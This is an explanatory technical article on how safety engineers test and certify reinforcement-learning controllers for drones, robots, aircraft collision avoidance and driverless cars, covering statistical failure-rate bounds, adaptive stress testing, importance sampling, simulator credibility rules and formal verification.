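The slowest policy was the most reliable, completing 88.4% of its 43 flights. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of its mishaps to hardware or development work rather than the policy. A safety engineer would still count them, because hardware faults also endanger passengers.

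The Delft drone also could not detect other drones, and in a race between four AI drones it flew into one and came third.

In January 2026 a human won the rematch. Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that the pilot MinChan Kim narrowly beat a drone from another team, TII Racing. They were tied at four races each when the drone hit a gate in the deciding race, according to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*. A researcher on the team said that unfamiliar lighting can affect the drone's camera and that turbulence from a nearby drone can make it lose control. She added that Kim could recover from a crash, but her team's drone could not. Neither report says whether TII Racing used RL, but the conditions she named would be just as difficult for a policy trained without them.

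### Learning on the real machine

Some researchers conclude that the agent should keep learning after it leaves the simulator. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) argue that some disturbances, such as freezing rain, are too hard to predict or simulate. They let an RL agent, the "student", learn on the real machine while a conventional controller, the "teacher", stands by to keep it safe.

The engineer specifies the limits the system must respect and a smaller region inside them. Suppose a walking robot must not tilt by more than 20°, and the engineer sets the inner boundary at 60% of that, or 12°. The student controls the robot until the tilt reaches 12°. The teacher then takes over and steers the robot back inside the inner region, where the student resumes control. The 8° margin allows for slow motors, computing time and communication delays.

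When the teacher takes over, it reads the robot's current state and updates a simple physics model:

$$e(t+1) = A\,e(t) + B\,a(t) + h(e(t))$$

Here $e$ is the difference between the robot's state and the teacher's target, and $a$ is the teacher's action. The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the physics near the current state, and $h$ stands for everything the model leaves out. The teacher computes its control law from $A$ and $B$. Mao and colleagues prove that this law keeps the robot within the limits and returns it to the inner region, as long as $h$ stays below a fixed bound.

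The student learns from the teacher's rescues as well as from its own experience. The closer the robot is to its limits, the more the student's updates draw on the rescues. In an example with five samples per update, two come from the teacher when the danger indicator is 0.4, and all five do when it reaches 1. This gives the student plenty of practice with dangerous situations, which are otherwise rare in its data.

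Mao and colleagues tested the method on a real four-legged robot. For comparison, they used an earlier safe-RL method to train a policy in a simulator with randomised friction and delays, but it failed to keep the real robot within its limits. With the teacher switched on, the robot stayed within them, even when the experimenters kicked it or dropped a load of about 1.8 kg on its back. They also switched the teacher off briefly to see what the student had learned, and found that it could walk safely after 20 episodes of 15 seconds, or five minutes of practice.

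The comparison was not entirely even. The simulated robot had trained to walk at 0.6 metres per second, but the experimenters set the real robot's target speed to 0.35 to show off their method. A policy trained over a range of speeds might have done better.

In a second experiment, a robot had to cross rough ground with patches of ice and reach four waypoints. A simulator stood in for the real world, so the experiment didn't directly test disturbances that nobody can simulate. With each of four rival methods, the robot fell or collided. The student and teacher together reached every waypoint in 45 seconds. The teacher, a conventional controller, also reached every waypoint on its own, but took 56 seconds and used about 23% more energy. Learning made the robot faster and more efficient, but the robot didn't need it to stay safe in this test.

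A student that never stops learning has no fixed policy to certify. Mao and colleagues can answer that safety depends on the teacher and on the rule for when it takes over, whatever the student has learned. But the proof that the teacher is safe requires a bound on the error $h$. This requires less than simulating every disturbance, because the engineer needs to know only how large the error can become, not what causes it. Mao and colleagues admit that the bound may not hold in unpredictable conditions, so they add a mechanism that estimates the error during operation and tries to compensate for it. An engineer who cannot simulate freezing rain would still have to show that the mechanism works in it.

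## How much testing would it take to bound the rate of failure?

InnoCube's retrained policy completed its 120° turn all six times. A policy that failed on 39% of its turns would still complete six in a row about one time in twenty, so these flights alone cannot rule out a failure rate that high. More successful flights would slowly lower the highest failure rate that remains plausible.

### Counting hours without a failure

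Suppose a frozen policy fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and that what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The probability that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. After such a run, the engineer can ask how high $\lambda$ would have to be for the run to have had only a 5% chance of happening:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

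The 95% upper limit on the hourly rate is therefore about $3/n$. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the engineer can claim a rate of at most one per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would have produced a failure.

To support a claim that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a test has to run for three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 billion hours, even if the system's true failure rate is within the limit.

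### The case against relying on tests

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made this argument about conventional software before deep RL existed, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli added that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

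They also examined whether testing could be shortened by recording how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolating. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to about 0.08% over successive fixes. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take around 340,000 years, so extrapolation doesn't make the testing practical.

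Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing improves reliability more and more slowly because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. After 40 failures in tests of a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate at that point.

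Littlewood and Strigini argue that a target can be meaningful even if nobody can test it. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure, which doesn't seem unreasonable to demand.

### 275 million miles

Road vehicles have an easier target, because the target is the death rate of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They applied the same failure-free formula to miles instead of hours and found that an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

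The mileage depends heavily on which outcome the test counts and what it has to show:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

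(The second row assumes that the fleet's rate is about the same as the human one. The third gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.)

Several assumptions make these figures optimistic. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known exactly, although it is an estimate and has been falling, from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. They also use an average for all US roads and all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, which are far more dangerous. Without motorcycles, the human rate would be lower, and the fleet would have to drive further to show that it matched that rate.

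Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is one per 3.7 million hours. Aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition is about 270 times stricter. A large car fleet can therefore collect enough evidence to compare itself with human drivers, but far less than an airliner would need to show that it meets the aviation limit.

### What driverless fleets have reported

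Waymo, the robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly Kalra and Paddock's figure. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. The reduction has held up as the mileage has grown. Waymo reported 92% at 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million.

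This doesn't complete the 275-million-mile test. The test requires no deaths, but Waymo's category combines deaths with serious injuries. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo also compares itself with human drivers on surface streets in its own cities, whereas Kalra and Paddock used the whole country. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

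The evidence on injuries is much stronger, and not all of it comes from Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, based on about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes. Carrier Management (2026) reports that injury crashes were 81% lower, but that the overall result varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.

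These figures show that a driverless system can have a lower rate of common kinds of crash than human drivers, but they are not a safety record for RL. They describe whole vehicles, with their sensors, maps and software, and it is unclear how much of that software was trained with RL. We therefore cannot tell from them whether RL helped.

### Why the bound is weaker for a learned policy

The $3/n$ limit applies to one frozen policy in one mix of conditions. RL makes both hard to hold fixed.

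If a policy fails for the first time after 3,000 hours and engineers retrain it, they have a new policy with no test hours. Littlewood and Strigini noticed the same difficulty with ordinary bug fixes. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without a failure. A programmer who patches conventional code can inspect the changed lines, which gives some reason to count the earlier hours as evidence, but a retrained network has no such lines to inspect. The Delft racing drone flew three successful flights after its accelerometer fix, which by themselves give an upper limit of 63% on its failure rate.

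Training also depends on a random seed, the number that determines the network's initial weights and the random choices made during exploration. Two runs of the same training code with different seeds produce different policies, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other. Developers often train several policies and keep the one that tests best, which can bias the results. Suppose they train 20 policies, each of which fails once per 100 hours on average, and test each for 100 hours. About seven will pass without a failure by luck. If the developers choose one of the seven and apply the $3/n$ formula to its test result, they get a limit of one failure per 33 hours, but the confidence in that limit is far below 95%. They need to test the chosen policy again and count only the new hours.

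A failure limit established in one region can also be wrong for another where a rare condition is more common. For example, a policy might fail about once an hour in freezing rain and never otherwise, in a region where freezing rain makes up one hour in 10,000. It has a 74% chance of completing a 3,000-hour test without a failure, which would support a limit of one failure per 1,000 hours. That limit is correct for the region, where the true rate is about one per 10,000 hours. But if the operator expands to a region where freezing rain makes up one hour in 100, the policy will fail about once per 100 hours, ten times the limit.

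Conventional software can also fail in unusual conditions, but an RL agent learns from the states it visits, so it may perform worst in conditions that were rare in training. Those conditions are likely to be rare in testing too, so engineers may have the least data where the policy is worst. The simulated delivery drone, for example, would have shown no failures if engineers had tested it only around a single tree on still days.

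### Starting from what engineers already know

A Bayesian would object that engineers never start from nothing. They know something about the design, the team and the machine's predecessors, and the test should update that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini agree with the approach, and they work out what it can deliver. They describe the engineer's initial belief about the failure rate with two numbers, $a$ and $b$. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of lasting another $t$ hours is

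$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}$$

For an engineer with no prior knowledge, $a=1$ and $b=0$, and the formula gives a 50% chance that the system will run without failure for as long again as it already has. With $a=1$ and a larger $b$, the prior belief counts as $b$ extra hours of failure-free running. For a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure, $b$ and $t_0$ must total a billion hours. A million hours of testing would supply 0.1% of that, and the other 99.9% would have to come from what the engineer believed before the test.

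A good record with the same development method could be a source of such belief. If a method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and the engineer started out ignorant, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes give 11/12. The same calculation applies to training runs. If ten seeds have all produced acceptable policies, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh will not. This also assumes that somebody could establish that the first ten were acceptable, which is the original problem again when the target is one in a billion.

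In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain important, because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. But even a small doubt can greatly raise the estimated probability of failure. Suppose an expert is 99.9% sure that an emergency system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. In the worst case, if the expert is wrong, the system always fails. The overall probability of failure is then about 1 in 900, and almost all of it comes from the 0.1% doubt.

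Prior evidence helps most when the target is modest enough that a few thousand hours of testing can confirm or contradict that evidence. At a target of 10⁻⁹, the claim rests almost entirely on the prior evidence, which needs its own justification.

### Asking less of each part

Engineers can also split the target between the policy and a separate backup. If the policy fails once per 1,000 hours and the backup misses one in a million of those failures, the combination fails once per billion hours. Showing that the policy meets its rate takes 3,000 failure-free hours, or about four months of continuous running. Testing alone would require about three million trials of the backup without a miss, but the backup may be simple enough to verify with other kinds of evidence.

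Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the backup is no more likely to fail when the policy fails. Butler and Finelli argue that tests cannot establish this for very reliable systems. They imagine three versions of a program that vote on each output, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. Each version fails once per 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the system's failure rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But if joint failures actually happen once per 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal none, and the engineers would accept an estimate more than 300 times too low.

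Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of the same program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A learned policy and its backup could also fail together if, say, both relied on a sensor that had iced over.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, see more promise in pairing a complex part with one that may contain no faults. They also mention setting a looser target for the whole system, at least when it first enters service. They think society should make that choice openly, as a decision about acceptable risk, rather than let engineers stretch the evidence to meet the stricter target.

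### Guarantees from sampled runs

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) develops a statistical guarantee specifically for RL policies, using the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework. The guarantee is that, with confidence $1-\delta$, the probability of breaking the safety requirement is at most $\epsilon$. The method needs a large sample of runs but no model of the physics.

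Prashant and Easwaran first train a policy with PPO from camera-like images, then record $N$ runs and label each one safe or unsafe. A second neural network compresses every image into a short list of numbers. In this compressed space, the algorithm draws two boundaries, one around a cautious estimate of the safe region and one around a generous estimate. Safety is most in doubt for the states between them. The agent then trains further from starting points that tend to lead to those states, and the algorithm recalculates the boundaries.

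The guarantee rests on an existing theorem. If $k$ of the $N$ runs break the requirement and the boundary has $m$ adjustable parameters, $\epsilon$ has to be large enough that

$$\binom{k+m-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+m-1}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^{i}(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}\le\delta$$

With no violations and one parameter, this reduces to $(1-\epsilon)^N \le \delta$, which is the failure-free bound again. Violations and extra parameters loosen the limit.

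Prashant and Easwaran tested the method on two standard simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs and a confidence level of 99.9%. The ranges below show the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation.

| Task | After initial training | After ordinary extra PPO training | After targeted extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a walking robot | 11–41% | 20–45% | 9–18% |
| CartPole, a cart balancing a pole | 21–48% | 21–43% | 10–15% |

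Targeted training narrowed the ranges a great deal, and the policies also earned more reward. But the best guarantee still allows a violation in 15% of runs, and the figures are averages over several seeds, so an individual policy could be worse. Prashant and Easwaran calculate their limits from a shortened version of the theorem. With no violations and one parameter, it gives a limit of zero, which no finite number of runs can justify. The full theorem gives 0.7%.

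They also assume that runs in training are distributed like runs in deployment, and call this trivial. For a real machine, this assumption means there is no sim-to-real gap.

Even a policy that never failed would need about seven billion runs to bound its failure rate at one in a billion with this confidence. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests more practical, as Littlewood and Strigini observed, but engineers then have to show that the simulator and the program that checks each run for failure are trustworthy.

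## Can simulated tests find rare failures sooner?

When engineers draw simulated conditions at random, a good controller completes almost every run safely, so most of the computing time reveals no failures. But engineers control the wind, sensor errors and other traffic in a simulator, so they can make dangerous conditions far more common than in reality.

Engineers may use simulated tests to find a failure they can study and fix, or to estimate how often failures happen. These are separate tasks, because a search can turn up a crash in ten minutes without showing whether that crash would happen once a year or once in a million years.

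### Training an opponent

One way to find failures is to train a second RL agent to cause them. In an ordinary simulation, the computer draws each disturbance, such as a gust or a turn by another aircraft, at random from a probability model. In adaptive stress testing, the second agent picks the disturbances. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe it, the agent observes the state $s$ of the simulator at each step, picks a disturbance $x$ and receives the reward

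$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a bonus for causing a failure, and $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to one. The miss distance matters most early on, when none of the agent's runs end in failure, because it lets the agent learn that a near miss is better than a distant one.

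The last line of the formula steers the agent towards likely failures. $p(x\mid s)$ is the likelihood of the disturbance under the probability model, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods. Suppose a strong gust has a 10% chance of hitting a drone in any second, and the agent has found two ways to crash the drone within six seconds. The first takes six gusts in a row, and its logarithms add up to −13.8. The second takes three gusts and three calm seconds, which is 729 times as likely. Its logarithms add up to −7.2, so the agent prefers it.

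Without this term, the agent could succeed by using absurd disturbances. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid that crash, so finding it is of little use to the designer.

### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA had supplied the prototypes as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so the testing agent could not observe the full state of the simulator. At each step, the agent chose the seed for the simulator's random-number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the agent could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led there, then try different ones.

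It used Monte Carlo tree search to decide which seeds to try. This algorithm stores sequences of choices as branches of a tree. It mostly explores branches that have earned high rewards, but adds a bonus for branches it has seldom tried.

Each search started with two aircraft on realistic courses that were likely to bring them close together. The agent controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction from ACAS X. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction and three seconds for later ones. The agent had 2,000 attempts, each up to 50 seconds long, to bring the aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

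The agent found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters. When Lee and colleagues gave plain random simulation the same computing time, it found none. In a separate test with three aircraft, the agent found a near collision in 25 of 100 encounters.

One of the near collisions resulted from the pilots' response time. ACAS X issued a climb instruction to the first aircraft, but by the time the pilot responded, the two aircraft had crossed in altitude and the first was climbing from below the second. ACAS X then reversed the instruction, but it was too late. Other near collisions required pilots to behave very strangely, for example by maneuvering hard against the instruction before obeying it. A designer could make ACAS X intervene earlier to cover such cases, but pilots would then receive more unnecessary alerts.

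The three-aircraft searches produced a more useful finding. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then gave all three the same climb rate, which did nothing to separate them. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The agent chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause near collisions, so the 18% is not the failure rate of ACAS X. Lee and colleagues also report a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the encounter with the delayed climb. This is not the failure rate either, because it describes one exact path, and a failure rate has to include every path that ends in a near collision. The search found no near collision in the other 82 encounters, which could mean that none was possible from those starting positions or that the search missed it.

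Lee and colleagues also searched for failures that occur in one system but not in another. They ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel simulators and rewarded the agent for making only one of them fail. Across 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. After retraining an RL policy, engineers could use the same comparison to search for situations in which the new version fails but the old one did not.

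Adaptive stress testing only needs to run the system under test, so it works equally well on hand-written software and neural networks. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) applies related search methods to an RL driving policy to make it safer. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses an adversary while optimising the driving policy itself.

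### Making failures common and correcting for it

To estimate a failure rate by plain simulation, an engineer runs the simulator $N$ times and counts the failures. If the true failure probability is $P_f$, the relative error of the estimate (its standard error divided by the true value) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P_f}{P_f\,N}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{P_f\,N}}$$

An engineer has to see about 100 failures to estimate the failure rate with a relative error of 10%. If the system fails once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs.

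Importance sampling reduces this number by making failures more common and then correcting for the change. Let $p(x)$ be the natural probability of a run $x$, and let $I(x)$ be 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The engineer draws runs from a different distribution, $q(x)$, in which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$P_f=\sum_x p(x)\,I(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,I(x)$$

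The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from $q$, which the engineer can estimate from $N$ such runs:

$$\hat P_f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,I(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Each failure counts in proportion to its weight $w$. If a run is 1,000 times as likely under $q$ as in the real world, its failure counts as one thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a drone crashes only if a gust hits it in every second of a six-second run. With a 10% chance of a gust each second, the probability of a crash is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. The engineer raises the chance of a gust to about 68%, and the drone now crashes in a tenth of the runs. Every crash involves the same six gusts, so every crash has the same weight, $10^{-6}/0.1=10^{-5}$. If 90 of 900 runs end in a crash, the estimate is

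$$\frac{90}{900}\times 10^{-5}=10^{-6}$$

The only thing left to chance is how many of the runs crash, so the relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.1}{0.1\times 900}}=0.1$$

Importance sampling has reached 10% relative error with 900 runs instead of 100 million.

In real problems, though, different failures usually have different weights. If a few failures have very large weights, they dominate the estimate, and the engineer needs many more runs to average out their effect. The ideal $q$ would produce only failures, each in proportion to its natural probability. A single run would then give the exact failure probability, but the engineer would need to know that probability already to construct this $q$.

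### Missing a failure mode

A badly chosen $q$ can also hide failures. Suppose the same drone's altitude sensor freezes in nine runs per million, regardless of the wind, and each freeze causes a crash. The true failure rate is now about ten per million. An engineer who doesn't know about the sensor fault raises only the chance of gusts. In 900 runs, there is less than a 1% chance of seeing a sensor crash, so the engineer will almost certainly report a rate of about one per million, with a relative error of 10%. Nothing in the results would show that the true rate is ten times higher.

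If the engineer's simulator never freezes the sensor, no number of runs will reveal the problem. The method is correct only if $q$ gives some probability to every failing run that can occur under natural conditions. Mixing in runs under natural conditions helps, but seeing the first sensor crash would take about 111,000 of them on average.

This is a particular danger with a learned policy. The designer of a hand-written controller often has some idea of which conditions will strain it and can choose $q$ accordingly, but a neural network may fail in conditions that no engineer would consider difficult. It therefore makes sense to search for several kinds of failure first, for example with adaptive stress testing, and to base the sampling distribution on the results. A failure that the search misses is still likely to be missing from the estimate.

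### Teaching traffic to be dangerous

Choosing $q$ by hand becomes impractical in traffic, where a dangerous situation may depend on what several drivers do over many seconds. Feng and colleagues used RL to choose $q$ in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Nature, 2023). They trained the simulated vehicles around an automated car to make hostile manoeuvres at moments when these could cause a crash, and weighted the results to keep the estimated crash rate unbiased.

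Ordinary deep RL struggles with this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the agent no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues call their method "dense" because it removes the uneventful states from the training data and connects the critical ones. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic.

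They claimed that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A speed-up of that size would reduce Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million failure-free miles to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But the speed-up varies between vehicles, because it depends on how well the hostile traffic matches the ways the car under test fails.

Later researchers have built on the idea. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense RL to generate adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the method as evidence that learning can actively expose failures. It proposes a "risk field" to give a learning agent frequent information about danger, so the agent doesn't have to rely on rare events such as crashes.

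### A precise answer about the wrong world

Even clever sampling only estimates how often the system fails in the simulator. In the gust example, the engineer estimated the crash rate to within about 10%, assuming that a gust has a 10% chance of hitting each second. If the real chance is 12%, the real crash rate is $0.12^6$, or about three per million. An error of a fifth in one input has made the answer wrong by a factor of three, and running the simulator for longer would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

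The figures for ACAS X depend just as heavily on the model of air traffic. In one set of nearly six million simulated encounters quoted by Lee and colleagues, ACAS X had a near collision in about one encounter in 5,700. In another set of 100,000, the rate was one in 53. The comparison with TCAS was more consistent. ACAS X had fewer near collisions in all three sets for which Lee and colleagues give figures, although the improvement ranged from 17% to 54%.

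Engineers can check only part of a simulator against real data. They can compare how often gusts occur, how fast a car brakes and how large its sensor errors are, as well as common outcomes such as stopping distances or near misses. But they can't directly check a simulated rate of one crash per million runs, because that would take the 100 million real runs they were trying to avoid. A simulator that matches common outcomes can still be wrong about crashes. The Delft racing drone's simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but its simulated crash rates did not.

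### What the UN rules ask of a simulator

Vehicle regulators accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer can also justify relying on the simulator. This process, called credibility assessment, is now part of the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, which the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the main text as UN Regulation No. 185, which covers vehicles from cars to buses and lorries. The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation.

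UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet "strict credibility criteria". rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* details these criteria, based on the draft Global Technical Regulation. (rFpro sells simulation software, so it has an interest in the subject.) Manufacturers must state what their simulation tools are suitable for, along with their limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They must also document numerical error estimates and explain any difference between simulated and real results.

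In the drone example, an engineer would have to explain where the 10% figure for gusts came from and how wrong it might be. A reviewer could then ask what the crash rate would be if the figure were 12%. The rules also require tests on tracks and public roads. Engineers can recreate some of the simulated failures there and see whether the real vehicle behaves the same way, which makes errors in the simulator easier to find.

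Before Regulation 185, a UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, already included an annex on the credibility of virtual tools. Simforge, another simulation vendor, says that EU rules on automated driving require manufacturers to store every version of the tools they use and to trace each piece of simulated data to the version that produced it. Without these records, a manufacturer that found a bug in its simulator couldn't tell which results to discard.

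Many details are still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes guidance on the new rules that was still a draft in the spring, with a revised version due in September. GlobalAutoRegs also lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins as unresolved issues in separate talks on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in UN vehicle regulations generally. The start date is also unclear. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* says Regulation 185 takes effect in January 2027, but Autonomous Vehicle International reported shortly after the adoption that the rules would enter into force in about a month.

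### Checking every scenario in a model

If a scenario is simple enough, engineers can check every version of it without sampling. Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, did this for a drone that has to fly to a destination while avoiding obstacles and no-fly zones. They described the drone, its flight rules and its surroundings as logical and arithmetic constraints, then gave them to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of constraints has a solution. The question they asked was

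$$\exists\,\theta,\ \exists\,X_{0:K}:\quad \text{Run}(X_{0:K},\theta)\ \wedge\ \neg\Phi(X_{0:K},\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is an arrangement of obstacles and no-fly zones, $X_{0:K}$ is a flight of up to $K$ steps, and $\Phi$ is the requirement that the drone stays safe and lands at its destination. Z3 searches for a permitted arrangement in which the drone, following its rules, fails. If it finds one, the engineer gets that arrangement and the flight that goes wrong. If it proves that none exists, the drone succeeds in every permitted arrangement, whereas adaptive stress testing can miss failures that do exist.

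Two obstacles and two no-fly zones can be arranged in about 5 × 10¹⁶ ways within the ranges that Ul Ain and colleagues give for obstacles and zones placed away from the drone's route. Z3 works on the ranges as a whole, so it does not have to try each arrangement.

On a grid with 100 cells per side, Z3 proved that no failure was possible in any of the 3,643 queries that kept obstacles and no-fly zones away from the drone's route. It found a failure in all 3,526 queries that allowed them on or near the route. No query took more than ten seconds, and in one, Z3 placed a no-fly zone across the drone's path in 0.41 seconds. Queries took longer on larger grids. Within a four-hour limit, Z3 answered about 39,000 queries with obstacles and zones away from the route on a grid with 25 cells per side, but only about 2,300 on a grid with 125.

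These results are less impressive than the number of combinations suggests. In the proof that Ul Ain and colleagues explain in detail, every obstacle and no-fly zone lies beyond the furthest point of the drone's route, so looking at the map would have given the same answer. The model also leaves out most of what makes flying difficult. Only the drone moves, and the model includes no speed, wind or sensor errors, so a proof about it would have missed both the gusts and the frozen sensor. The solver checks the drone's position only at grid points, so the drone could clip an obstacle between two of them without breaking any requirement.

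The drone's policy is also hand-written and very simple. The drone moves one cell at a time towards its destination, climbs when it meets an obstacle and sidesteps no-fly zones. Ul Ain and colleagues could write these rules as constraints, which is much harder to do for a large neural network. Lee and colleagues couldn't do this for ACAS X because they had only a compiled program, but they could run it as many times as they liked.

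## Why can a learned policy not be checked like ordinary software?

A learned policy is a long list of numbers, and engineers have no obvious way to connect those numbers to the requirements. Unlike the drone that Ul Ain and colleagues checked, it has no hand-written rules that a reviewer could read.

### From requirements to weights

Suppose engineers replace the gearbox table with a small neural network that has two layers of 64 neurons. The network takes the speed, revs and gear as its input $x$ and calculates a value for each of the three actions:

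$$h_1=\max(0,\,W_1x+b_1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,W_2h_1+b_2),\qquad Q=W_3h_2+b_3$$

Together, the $W$s and $b$s contain 4,611 learned numbers, usually called weights. In a hand-written controller, one line of code implements requirement R1 (no downshift in first gear). In the network, most weights affect most decisions, so an engineer can't pick out a group of weights that implements R1.

An engineer cannot check a learned policy's weights one by one, because a single weight has no correct value to compare it with. Conventional software can also contain thousands of numbers. Some aircraft fuel gauges, for example, rely on large lookup tables. But each entry in such a table means something by itself, such as the amount of fuel at a given sensor reading, so an engineer can compare it with a measurement.

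Aviation testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. If no test has reached a line, that line may contain an undiscovered error or serve no requirement. This works because conventional code branches, so different situations run different lines. The network's code does the same multiplications and additions for every input. One test at 10 metres per second in second gear runs all of it, so coverage can reach 100% without any test in first gear.

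Testers could instead record whether each neuron's output was zero or positive. A few dozen varied tests might produce both results for most of the 128 neurons. But the neurons act in combination, and there are up to about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations of zero and positive outputs, although many can never occur.

Engineers can try all 1,705 of the gearbox's states, but the network that steered InnoCube takes 39 inputs. Even if each input had only ten possible values, there would be 10³⁹ combinations, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3 × 10²² years.

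If engineers can't trace the weights to requirements, they can try tracing them to what produced them. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that regulators must assess the training data and validation methods as well as the software. Errors in training data can also spread further than errors in ordinary input. Van Wesel and Goodloe point out that a noisy sensor can affect everything a learned program later does, not just its output for one reading.

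In reinforcement learning, the agent generates its own training data by acting, so there is no fixed dataset to inspect. A reviewer can trace the policy back to the simulator, the random seed and the reward, but only the reward describes what the designer wanted.

### The reward as a specification

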